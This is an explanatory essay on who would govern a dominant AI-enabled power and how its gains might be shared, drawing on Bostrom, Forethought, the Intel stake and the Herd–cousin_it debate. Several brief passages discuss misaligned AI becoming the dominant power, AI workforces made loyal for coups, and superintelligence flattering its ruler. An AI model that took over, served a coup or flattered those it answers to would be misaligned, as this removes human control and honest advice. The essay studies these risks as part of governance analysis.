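# Who controls a dominant AI-enabled power, and how widely its gains are shared

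## What a single AI-enabled power would be

Advanced artificial intelligence might one day make a single company, state or coalition a dominant power, meaning one so far ahead that no other actor could effectively oppose it. An AI system could also become the dominant power itself if its developers lost control of it. Writers on AI governance call a world with one top power unipolar, and a world in which several powers can check one another multipolar. No dominant power of this kind exists today, and people who have thought carefully about the question disagree on whether one ever will.

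### The basic terms

Most arguments for expecting a dominant power begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Economists usually use the term for AI that can do essentially all the useful work that people do, but its meaning has never been settled. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, traces an early definition to debates on international security in 1997. It covered systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets the bar higher, at the level of top human experts in essentially all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. The newsletter Noahpinion treats AGI as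 already here and remarks that the world looks much as it did before. For the question of dominance, the leader's distance ahead of everyone else matters more than whether its AI counts as AGI.

Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it in *Superintelligence* as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The usual account of how AGI would lead to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. If each generation of models is better than the last at building its successor, progress could compound. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes the inference that superintelligence will soon follow automated AI research as almost the default story of AI progress.

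Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims it was meant to have. Developers write some of those aims down in a model specification, sometimes called a constitution, which states how the system should behave and whose instructions it should follow. A specification can ask for more or less obedience. In Wiblin's interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a range. At one end is an AI that, like a hammer, is purely an extension of its user's will. At the other is an AI with goals wholly its own, which helps people only if they pay it or if it happens to want to. He thinks the interesting debate is about where between the two AI should sit. The choice matters politically for a dominant power, because a perfectly obedient system will carry out whatever its holder orders.

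A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. How large that is depends on what rivals have at the time. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

History offers few clear precedents. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, opened an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, and participants considered two possible cases. The first was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies had also helped the Spaniards. The second was the American monopoly on the atomic bomb just after 1945. One participant thought the United States could have used it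 to dominate the world, but another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of huge territories and most of its industry. Grace found American domination plausible but added that any small group inside the bomb project would have had a hard time seizing the world that way. People who fear that a few will capture superintelligence disagree about whether it would need a state behind it, as the bomb did.

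### Bostrom's singleton

The most general name for a world under one authority is *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency would have at least the power to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition depends on the domain, so a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

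In Bostrom's examples, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine strong enough that nobody could thwart its plans. It might also have no government in the ordinary sense. Bostrom imagines a moral code whose followers must favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can monitor one another well enough, the holdouts find it in their own interest to join. If the code covers enough of life to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, it counts as an agency in his broad sense. The result could be much the same if all cultures converged on the same values.

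World government is only one type of singleton, and the term doesn't specify who rules, by what right, or how harshly. Bostrom says explicitly that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain many different, independent people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and those people or their elected representatives could decide how it acts. A machine singleton might only guarantee security, and people might barely notice it in daily life.

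According to Bostrom, all the variants can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. Another problem on his list is that a state, an elite group or one individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to appropriate enormous resources. That could itself produce a singleton, but Bostrom notes that a singleton people had set up beforehand could have distributed the benefits more fairly.

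A decisive strategic advantage is a position that one actor holds over others and may choose not to use, whereas a singleton is an order already in force. A singleton can arise by treaty or shared norms, without any one actor having gained a lead. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. He cited the long movement from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, as well as better surveillance, though he also thought that cryptography might make a singleton less likely. His guess is about the very long run, so the claim that AI could produce a dominant power soon needs a more specific argument.

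### From the first AGI project to a world government

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) argues for taking seriously the possibility that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government without anyone having set out to found one. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that a world government is the most likely outcome. They allow that progress may hit bottlenecks, rivals may soon catch up, misaligned AI may take over, or governments may manage a coordinated response. They wrote the note for Forethought, a research organisation, and present it as work in progress on a line of research that they do not currently plan to continue.

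If alignment is achievable, somebody must decide what the AGI is aligned to, which in practice means writing its model specification. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say on what unclear parts of the specification mean and whether to change it. By default, the project therefore has ultimate control over how its AGI behaves, and over the later systems that this AGI helps to build.

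The intelligence explosion comes next. If it is large enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project's lead over the rest of the world becomes a decisive strategic advantage unless other actors check it quickly. MacAskill and Hadshar give a list, which they call speculative, of what such a project might soon be able to do: automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, stop anyone else from developing superintelligence, and take control of resources in space.

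At that point, they argue, the project determines what happens to the world next. It might give power back, for instance by publishing its models openly or by giving political leaders the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), but nobody could force it to.

The argument depends mostly on its middle step, which MacAskill and Hadshar say depends on three factors: the speed at which AI capabilities improve; the scale of the improvement, meaning how long it stays rapid and so how capable the resulting systems become; and concentration, the extent to which the intelligence explosion can run without chips, data or other help from outsiders. They concede that nobody knows how any of these will turn out, and conclude only that the evidence does not rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. The note calls an intelligence explosion "fairly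 likely" but does not defend that estimate.

A lead of a given length confers a much larger advantage when capability grows faster. Suppose that a leader and a follower both double their capability every *T* months, and that the follower trails by *L* months. The leader is then always 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the follower. With a lead of six months and a doubling time of three months, the factor is 4, which puts the follower at a disadvantage but is far from world domination. If capability doubles every week, the same lead gives a factor of about 67 million. These figures are only illustrative, because no one has a scale on which capability doubles this neatly, but they show how two people can agree on the size of a company's lead and still disagree completely about how much it matters.

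In the 2014 discussion of Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity rose a thousandfold, and would have only a modest fraction of world output if it rose ten-thousandfold. Another participant objected that a project would only need to gain control of a well-chosen part of the world, such as the major armies, rather than outproduce the whole. Christiano agreed that very fast changes could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but without such changes he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

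The kind of organisation that gets there first also matters. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor it, and can take it over by force. A government-led project has no such authority above it. Other countries might still restrain it by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed for chip-making, until they got access to the model weights. Such threats would work less well against a consortium of governments, which would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain.

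If the assumption that the AI is aligned fails, the project controls nothing and the AI itself may become the dominant power, so it hardly matters who sits on the project's board. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* went further and argued that even aligned AGI leads to AI takeover. On this argument, its human masters could raise themselves to the AI's level of intelligence and would then no longer be human rulers in any familiar sense, while an AI built to prevent that would itself be setting the limits. The objection is a fair warning against assuming that the rulers would remain ordinary humans. It still matters who gives the AI its first instructions, because those people would decide whether anyone is raised in this way, and who.

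### Reasons to doubt that one power will emerge

The most technical doubts concern timing. Training a new frontier model now takes about three to six months, so in a close race the leader completes only one or two rounds of self-improvement before the next competitor begins its own. Returns also seem to diminish, since each gain in a model's performance has tended to require a multiple of the computing power used for the previous one. New chips, power stations and data centres take months or years to build, however clever the designer. A leader that could beat any one competitor may also be unable to beat several together, and competitors who see it pulling away have strong reason to join forces, which would tend to produce a few wary AI powers in rough balance. These seem to me strong reasons to doubt that a slow or moderate intelligence explosion would produce a single dominant power, but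 weaker ones if the explosion is very fast. An AI that could improve itself without a new training run would escape the months-long cycle, a cyberattack on competitors' training runs might widen a small lead quickly, and a coalition needs time to form.

In the interview *Plural AI* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, argues that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly. Large language models lack the network effects that tied users to one operating system, and customers can easily switch between models. He thinks competition among several companies with closed models already makes a monopoly less likely, and that models whose weights anyone can download reduce the chance further. In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam also argues that a plural world would be better, because the over-concentration of power lay behind some of the worst catastrophes of the last century.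 That is a reason to want many powers, but not evidence that they will emerge. The economic argument does bear on the forecast, but it applies only to companies that keep selling their best systems. Customers' ability to switch does not constrain a laboratory that keeps its strongest model to itself and uses it for AI research.

Neither line of doubt shows that a dominant power is impossible, and MacAskill and Hadshar do not show that one is coming. Any conclusion about how to govern such a power is therefore conditional on one emerging.

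### Who could govern it

If a dominant power emerged and its AI followed instructions, those instructions could come from a company's leadership, a national government or an institution of many countries. MacAskill and Hadshar expect a privately built AGI to be aligned by default either to the chief executive or to whatever the company's governance rules prescribe. A government might run the project from the beginning or take over a company that had become too powerful to leave alone. A multinational institution could be anything from a United Nations body to a smaller coalition of democracies, the form MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively favour.

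## Controlling the power and sharing in its gains

The people who decide what a dominant power does need not be the people who gain from it. Control rights are rights to decide what it does and to appoint or remove those who decide. Benefit rights are claims on its gains, whether in money, goods, access to AI or equity, with or without a vote. An ordinary company share combines the two, because it carries a vote and pays a dividend, so people tend to talk about "ownership" as if it were one thing.

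Control over a power and a share in its gains can exist separately. A former employee with a company pension has a claim on the company's money but no say in its business. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, uses American defence firms as an example of control without ownership. The US government typically owns no part of Lockheed Martin or Boeing but has a great deal of control over them. It is the main buyer of their military products, it grants or refuses security clearances, it stations its own staff in their plants, and under the Defense Production Act it can make them put its orders first.

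### How to tell who is in control

A good place to start in working out who controls an AI-enabled power is with whoever can write and amend the model specification, because they can set the power's aims. A board with authority over the budget but not the specification would have less control than its title suggests.

The number of people who must agree also matters. If a change to the specification needs seven votes out of nine, three dissenters can block it, though they can't make changes themselves. The powers to block and to direct are both control rights, but a veto doesn't help when the problem is that nobody acts. Bostrom describes a way to build a veto into hardware. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages at intervals to an AGI company's data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. If there were twelve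 countries and the data centres needed at least five messages, any eight countries could shut them down by withholding their messages, but seven could not. The countries could do this without owning shares in the company, but they couldn't tell it what to build.

Those who decide may have to answer to someone who can remove them. A list on Cold Takes, the blog of AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky, covers the details that designers of any governing body have to settle, including who votes and how often, what term limits apply, which decisions need a supermajority, and how hard it is to change the constitution. Most of these affect how easily leaders can be removed. For example, an annual election does little to hold incumbents accountable if they can choose the voters or postpone the vote.

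Removal comes too late for decisions that nobody can undo. A new board can rewrite last year's budget, but it can't recall model weights that its predecessors published, and it may be unable to restore a rival power that they disarmed. The same goes for an amendment that takes away everyone else's right to amend. The rules could require wider agreement for such decisions than for routine ones, if someone has identified them beforehand.

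The people with formal control, who are entitled to decide, may also differ from those with actual control, whose orders others obey. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) explains that a small investor's stake is usually too low to justify the effort of studying a company's voting papers, so many don't take part and an unrepresentative few make the decisions. In other cases, the people entitled to decide follow orders from people who have no formal right to decide.

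### What counts as a share of the gains

Bostrom imagines a future in which one slightly generous person owns 1,000 galaxies and gives 0.1% of them to the people now alive. That is one galaxy, or by his calculation ten solar systems per person, so a tiny percentage gives everyone an enormous amount. Real promises often specify how much will be shared or who will receive it, but not both. A company that pledged a tenth of its profits to "the public" would have specified the amount, but "the public" might mean its customers, its home country or the world.

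The amount can be a fixed sum or a fraction of something that changes, such as a company's profits. A payment of $1,000 a year is predictable, but it would look trivial if the economy grew a hundredfold. A percentage of profits would keep pace with the company but pay nothing in a year without profits.

Benefits also take different forms. Cash lets people choose what to buy. Access means use of the AI itself, such as free medical advice or an allowance of computing power, and the provider can restrict it later. Equity pays out over time, and its holder can usually sell it. Having one doesn't guarantee another. Bostrom accepts that the US government might restrict sales of the strongest systems abroad, even to countries whose citizens had invested in the company that made them. Those investors could receive dividends from the company without being allowed to use its strongest systems.

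The solar systems in Bostrom's example are a gift, so the recipients can only ask for them. If the recipients were entitled to them, they could go to a third party, usually a court, with the power to make the giver hand them over. A real entitlement therefore requires someone other than the giver to have a small amount of control, even if the recipient has none, so benefit rights are not fully independent of control rights.

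### A company with three classes of share

Bostrom proposes a company that would build AGI with investors from every country and might issue shares with unequal votes. In his illustration, all shares receive profits, but a class A share carries 1 vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might buy class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties. He doesn't say how many shares of each class there would be.

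| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Part of the profit | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 900 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

Class C has 1% of the profit and about 85% of the votes, while class A has 90% of the profit and under 8% of the votes. Classes A and B together have only about 15% of the votes. Six of the ten class C shares carry 6,000 of the 11,800 votes, so one person who held those six would have a majority with 0.6% of the profit. Requiring a two-thirds majority would only raise the number of shares needed from six to eight.

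The charter could protect class A without changing any of these numbers. It might require each class to approve certain changes separately. Class A holders could then block a cut to their dividend, though they still could not choose the directors. Bostrom says that both profits and votes should ideally be widely distributed. Large AI companies already separate profits from votes to some extent. He observes that anyone can buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, but a few people hold the controlling stakes.

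### A generous autocrat and a closed democracy

An autocrat who controls a dominant power could divide all its gains equally among everyone on Earth. This order would be egalitarian in income but still a tyranny, because the autocrat would set the aims alone, need nobody's agreement, answer to no one with the power of removal, and be able to cancel the payments at any time. A decree making the payments a legal right would change little while the autocrat could dismiss the judges. The payments also would not replace a say in the laws people live under, which the autocrat would still make alone.

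A democracy could control the dominant power through free elections and keep all the gains for its own citizens. Rights to control the power and share in its gains would then be broad among citizens, but foreigners would have neither. Bostrom points out that the United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so a nationalised American AGI project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence, even if it stayed under effective democratic control at home, which he thinks is far from certain. Such a country would govern itself democratically, but most of the people subject to its power would have no vote. If its voters decided to share the gains with foreigners, those foreigners would be in much the same position as the autocrat's subjects, because they would depend on a decision they had no part in.

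### The American stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 9.9% in the chipmaker Intel. Intel is not a dominant power, but the agreement is a real contract that separates the benefits of ownership from voting power. It may be a model for AI companies. President Trump has said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

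The government paid with money it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, gives the terms. Of the $8.9 billion, $5.7 billion came from grants under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Department of Defense. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares to the Department of Commerce. About 275 million were due at closing, and the other 159 million went into escrow for release as the Secure Enclave payments arrived. If some payments never arrive, the department gets half of the leftover shares for free and Intel cancels the rest. The department also received warrants to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51% within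 five years. The department could not sell anything for the first year. Intel also announced that the deal would end the profit-sharing and claw-back terms on an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

As a benefit right, the stake is large but its value is uncertain. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, valued the 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. The government's percentage also changes with the number of shares outstanding. Intel (2026) had 5,044 million that July, so even the whole block would come to less than 9%. It is harder to say who benefits. At $24 billion the stake is worth roughly $70 for each American, but the shares belong to the government, and the published terms entitle no citizen to a payment. According to Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio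 That Nobody Can Size*, which relays an investigation by Fortune, the rise in the stake's value did not seem to appear in any federal budget document.

The people involved in the Intel deal gave incompatible accounts of how much control it gave the government. Intel called the stake "passive ownership", with no board seat and no governance or information rights. eNCA's *Trump, Intel announce deal giving US a 10% stake in chipmaker* (2025) quotes Trump's claim that the country now "fully owns and controls 10%" of the company. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told CNBC a few days earlier that the shares would be non-voting. The signed agreement does give the shares votes, but the Commerce Department must use them to support the board's nominees and recommendations, unless the law forbids it or the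 vote concerns a breach of the agreement, Intel's ability to meet its obligations under it, or serious harm to the company's relationship with the government.

On ordinary questions, the government's pledge to vote with the board formally strengthens the directors rather than the government. Shares with no votes would not have the same effect. Suppose that every share votes and a proposal needs a simple majority. If the government's 9.9% had no votes, opponents of the board could win with just over 45% of all the shares. With the block pledged to the board, they need just over 50%, which is more than 55% of the shares in other hands. Intel warned its other shareholders that they would lose voting influence, and a shareholder lawsuit seems to be aimed partly at this pledge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm's Sale of 10% to US*.

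Papers from the lawsuit also bear on actual control. Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel* quotes notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer conceded that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. According to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), the board's minutes record that it found the terms unattractive, but it approved them anyway. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including faster payment of the grants.

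If the notes are accurate, the government had this influence before it owned any shares. It came from the unpaid grants, and perhaps also from Trump's public demand two weeks earlier that Intel's chief executive resign. Officials also had influence at the chip designer Nvidia in November 2026. *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes how Nvidia's directors reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after senior officials had weighed in, and Trump said that he had persuaded them. In both cases the directors made the formal decision, so the government's board seats would be a poor measure of its power over these companies, most of which came from elsewhere.

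### Votes without profit

A trust can have the right to elect a company's directors while its trustees take none of the profits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is roughly this kind of arrangement. The US government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel gives it a narrower power, a veto over certain decisions, regardless of the share's financial value. Because trustees don't get richer when the company cuts corners, they should find it easier than investors to turn down a profitable but dangerous product. But they may have political aims, which control of a dominant power would serve far better than dividends would. A trust therefore raises the same questions about agreement and removal as any other arrangement.

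Trustees with enough control could also end the separation by voting themselves large salaries, hiring firms they own or rewriting the charter to give themselves part of the profits. A government legally does something similar when it taxes companies it doesn't own. People with only benefit rights find it harder to gain control. A class A shareholder who grows rich on dividends can try to buy class C shares or hire lobbyists, but that takes a willing seller or a decision-maker open to persuasion. Courts normally keep trustees and majority shareholders in check, but they can do so only while those in control obey them.

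Benefits held without control may not be secure, as Intel's experience suggests. The Biden administration had awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion in CHIPS Act grants, payable as it met construction and production targets. According to TechSpot, Intel had received only about $2.2 billion when the Trump administration froze the remaining payments in March 2025. The administration later released the money in exchange for shares. The Commerce Department argues that the Act gives it discretion over such terms. After signing the agreement, Intel told investors that the department could amend it unilaterally to comply with later changes in federal law, and that enforcing a contract against a government is inherently uncertain. Intel's shareholders could at least sue, but people with a claim on a dominant power might find no court able to enforce it. They would then depend on the power's willingness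 to keep giving when it needed nothing from them.

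## Does it matter more who governs than how many powers there are?

If outsiders could only hope that a dominant power kept giving, a great deal would depend on who governed it. A stronger claim is that this matters more than whether the world has one top power or several. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Calling a world unipolar fixes the number of top powers but leaves open who makes the decisions inside the one that remains.
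2. A dominant power faces little pressure from outside, so its conduct mostly reflects how it governs itself.
3. Different governors would use the same power in very different ways.
4. Outcomes therefore vary more among unipolar worlds than they do between unipolar worlds and multipolar ones.

Bostrom's 2005 definition of a singleton already covered both a world republic and a world dictatorship. Stein-Perlman (2021), in *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, used "governance problem" to mean the problem of getting whoever controls a superintelligence to use it well. He expected a singleton's choices to depend on its controller's values and decision-making structure, and on the ideas about AI that were popular at the time. He also wrote the chance of a great future as the chance of getting powerful AI that does what its controllers want, multiplied by the chance that they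 use it well. Solving alignment raises only the first. The post now carries a note that he no longer endorses it, but it remains a clear early statement of the idea.

### Fast progress favours small groups

A unipolar world could have almost any kind of government, but the number of powers and the kind of government tend to be correlated. The fast, self-contained AI progress most likely to produce a dominant power also favours small groups. A legislature that takes months to pass a law will struggle to supervise a project whose capabilities change every week, and a project that needs nobody else's chips or data has to consult few people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, even in an established democracy. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of paying more attention to decentralised futures, argues that putting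 ultimate power in one organisation also sets off an intense contest for its top posts, which ruthless people often win.

Someone who learned only that the world had become unipolar should think it more likely that a few people were running it. How much more likely depends on how it became unipolar. A consortium of governments would be harder to stop than a company, but it would also give more people a say. The link between unipolarity and narrow control is weakest if governments agree on the arrangements before anyone has a decisive lead, and strongest if a secretive project gains that lead alone. In the second case, the rest of the world may never get a later chance to choose who governs.

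### What outsiders can still do

Every dominant power would first pass through a period in which it was strong but others could still stop it. Outside pressure might shape its rules then, even if such pressure could not govern its conduct once it was dominant. MacAskill and Hadshar expect countries that fear a world government to consider threatening war, embargoing chipmaking parts, stealing model weights, taking shortcuts on safety to catch up, or launching military strikes. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* similarly argues that nuclear-armed rivals might strike first merely because they believed a takeover was coming.

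This leverage doesn't last. Withholding a component works only until the leader can make it, and threatening war works only until the leader can disarm whoever threatens it. Outsiders would therefore need to use their leverage to win something that outlasts it, such as copies of the model weights, seats on the governing board, or cryptographic keys of the kind Bostrom proposes. A promise of restraint would give little protection, because the leader could break it once the danger had passed. Pressure can also backfire, because a project that expects sabotage has good reason to work in secret and let fewer people decide.

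Even without outsiders, an AI could restrain a ruler whom no court could reach, if its model specification requires it to refuse certain orders and nobody can quietly change that document. Any assessment of how a dominant power governs itself therefore has to include the specification as well as the people in charge.

### Would all governors end up in much the same place?

Who governs would matter little if every governor did roughly the same thing, whether good or bad. Stein-Perlman came close to the pessimistic version of this view. He thought almost any group of people would accept a bargain that gave humanity ten billion years of wonderful life on Earth but never let it use resources outside the solar system. If good lives on an astronomical number of planets are astronomically better than good lives on one, accepting the bargain would lose nearly all the possible value. By that standard,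 he wrote, it made no major difference whether Google, the United States or North Korea developed superintelligence, since none of them wanted the best use of it.

That conclusion depends entirely on the standard used to judge outcomes. A utopia limited to Earth and a North Korean world state are about as far apart as two futures can be for the people who have to live in them, but someone who judges outcomes by the use of distant galaxies may consider both failures.

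*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, rejects the view that people with power would tend, on reflection, to discover what is good and to want it. If that view were right, even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of turning out very well. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the paper believed this. People with different moral views agree today on goods such as health and wealth because these help with almost any aim, so their agreement may break down once everyone has plenty of them. Some moral agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, for example, after intense pressure from the US federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

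People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more. Two people who set out from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. A superintelligent adviser could correct a ruler's mistakes about facts and logic, but rulers who began with different values could still reach different conclusions. Rulers of a dominant power would have vast resources, nobody to placate and unlimited time to think, so on MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasoning they should differ from one another more than today's leaders do.

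### Would absolute power make rulers kinder?

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thinks it probably would. He debated the question with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). They exchanged private drafts for about ten rounds over a month, each revising to answer the other's points, and still disagreed when they published.

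Herd calls a person basically good if they wish others more good than ill, which he thinks is true of the vast majority. He blames circumstances for the fact that past rulers often behaved much worse than this suggests. Kings who lost their thrones might see their families tortured, they needed their subjects' labour, and their advisers had reasons to lie to them. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd also believes that circumstances shape character, so long years of safety and truthful advice would make a mildly kind ruler kinder. He puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10% for the individuals most likely to gain control, but stresses that he is very unsure.

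His longer companion essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), discusses late Russian serfdom. Herd argues that nobles exploited their serfs mainly out of greed and fear of ruin, and only rarely out of sadism. He admits that everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models, so the example is weak evidence. A critic commented that it also misses the point, because ordinary evil consists of hurting other people for a small gain. Herd replied that a ruler whose superintelligence could outproduce everyone else would have no such gain to make.

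cousin_it argues that history shows subjects faring worse as the ruler's power over them grows. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. Leopold wanted Congolese rubber, whereas a ruler with superintelligence would need nobody's labour. But cousin_it notes that the early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans either, and this did not save them. Herd answers that the settlers wanted their land. A ruler with land to spare might therefore be generous, but cousin_it replies that he might prefer to use it for new creatures made to his taste, or for the few existing people he liked best. This seems the most damaging point against Herd, because a ruler who can give at little sacrifice is likely to give a lot away, but that doesn't settle who receives it.

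Herd's argument also assumes that the superintelligence would tell its ruler the truth. cousin_it expects rulers to insist on an AI that agrees with them, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government. Herd thinks a superintelligence would be unlikely to flatter anyone by accident, so a ruler who wanted flattery would have to ask for it. He concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to collect sycophants and that some would ask for flattery.

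One commenter worried that comfort leads to complacency. To this commenter, Herd seemed to assume a small, constant chance each day that the ruler would ask for the kind of help that leads to a good future, which would become a near certainty over enough centuries. But the ruler might first make some other request that altered his own mind and closed off the better path. Suppose, using invented figures, that each day he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of asking for help to become wiser and a 1 in 1,000 chance of locking himself into something worse. The chance that wisdom comes first is then only about 1 in 11, however long he lives, so unlimited time helps only while mistakes remain reversible. Herd answered that the ruler need not improve, because an ordinary person's goodwill, backed by superintelligence, would be enough. He added that people without such goodwill are overrepresented in positions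 of power.

Herd may well be right that a ruler with nothing to fear would have fewer motives for cruelty than past tyrants had. No ruler has ever held secure and absolute power, so neither Herd nor cousin_it can test the claim against a real case. But Herd still writes that it matters a lot which individual gains power. He thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, since it lowers the risk of an exceptionally bad ruler, and that a group directed by the public would be much better still. Even if a ruler did become kind, nobody could remove him if he later changed.

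### From one ruler to eight billion people

MacAskill and Hadshar roughly measure how much the breadth of control matters by counting orders of magnitude in the number of people represented. Moving from a single ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people adds eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people adds only about one more. They conclude that avoiding autocracy does far more for moral diversity than turning a coalition of democracies into a global democracy. The eight countries they think most likely to join such a coalition are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Together they have roughly 750 million people, so including everyone else would multiply the number represented by about eleven.

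The comparison works only if each tenfold increase in the number of people represented brings the same benefit, and there is no obvious reason why it should. If powerholders were a random sample of humanity, the expected share with good values would be the same among ten as among ten million, though it would vary more in the smaller group. Larger numbers raise the average outcome only if people with good values can achieve disproportionately much with a little power, perhaps because they can trade.

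Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a model in which that happens. A few powerholders, called bodhisattvas, want to fill the universe with flourishing lives. A few rivals want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Everyone else cares mostly about the Milky Way, so distant galaxies are cheap. If *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, all equally wealthy, buy up those galaxies, the fraction of possible value achieved is *B*/(*B* + *R*), or zero if there are no bodhisattvas. If 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival, the expected fraction with *N* powerholders is ½ × (1 − 0.9998^*N*).

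| Powerholders | Expected share of possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

This curve rises almost in proportion to the number of powerholders and then goes flat, so it isn't logarithmic. The logarithmic shape comes from uncertainty about how rare bodhisattvas are. Forethought's estimate ranges from 1 person in 4 to 1 in a million. If each tenfold band in that range is about equally likely, each tenfold increase in powerholders has about the same chance of adding the first bodhisattva. The gains stop somewhere between 100,000 and a million powerholders.

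Forethought gets a similar result for goods that everyone values a little, such as a shared moral cause. If people value a dollar spent on the cause at a fraction *m* of a dollar spent on their own projects, a deal in which everybody contributes is worthwhile once there are at least 1/*m* of them. With *m* at one thousandth, a thousand people are enough. Forethought guesses that *m* lies between one millionth and 1, so these gains also stop at around a million people. Most of the benefit of having equals who will argue with you comes by the time there are ten to a hundred people. More powerholders also make it more likely that one of them wants to destroy everything. If a single person could do that, which Forethought thinks fairly unlikely, adding people beyond about 10,000 would do more harm than good.

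On these models, the best number is between 10,000 and a million. Forethought believes the true figure is higher, partly because extreme concentration of power is unfair and coups tend to put bad people in power. The models support MacAskill and Hadshar's view that a global democracy would add little moral diversity to a large coalition. They also imply that a ruling class of a million would do about as well as a democracy of 750 million. Anyone who finds that hard to accept probably objects to oligarchy for reasons other than its lack of moral diversity.

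The models also assume that powerholders differ as much as two people picked at random from the whole world. Staff of one laboratory who seized power together would be far more alike than that. Citizens of eight rich allied countries would also be more alike, though to a lesser degree. Representing people also doesn't give them power. If a president alone instructs the AI, a country of 340 million may have only one powerholder in Forethought's sense. If a majority decides every question, people with a view held by 1 person in 10,000 get nothing for it, however many people vote. Most of the eight orders of magnitude disappear unless minorities keep some resources or influence to bargain with.

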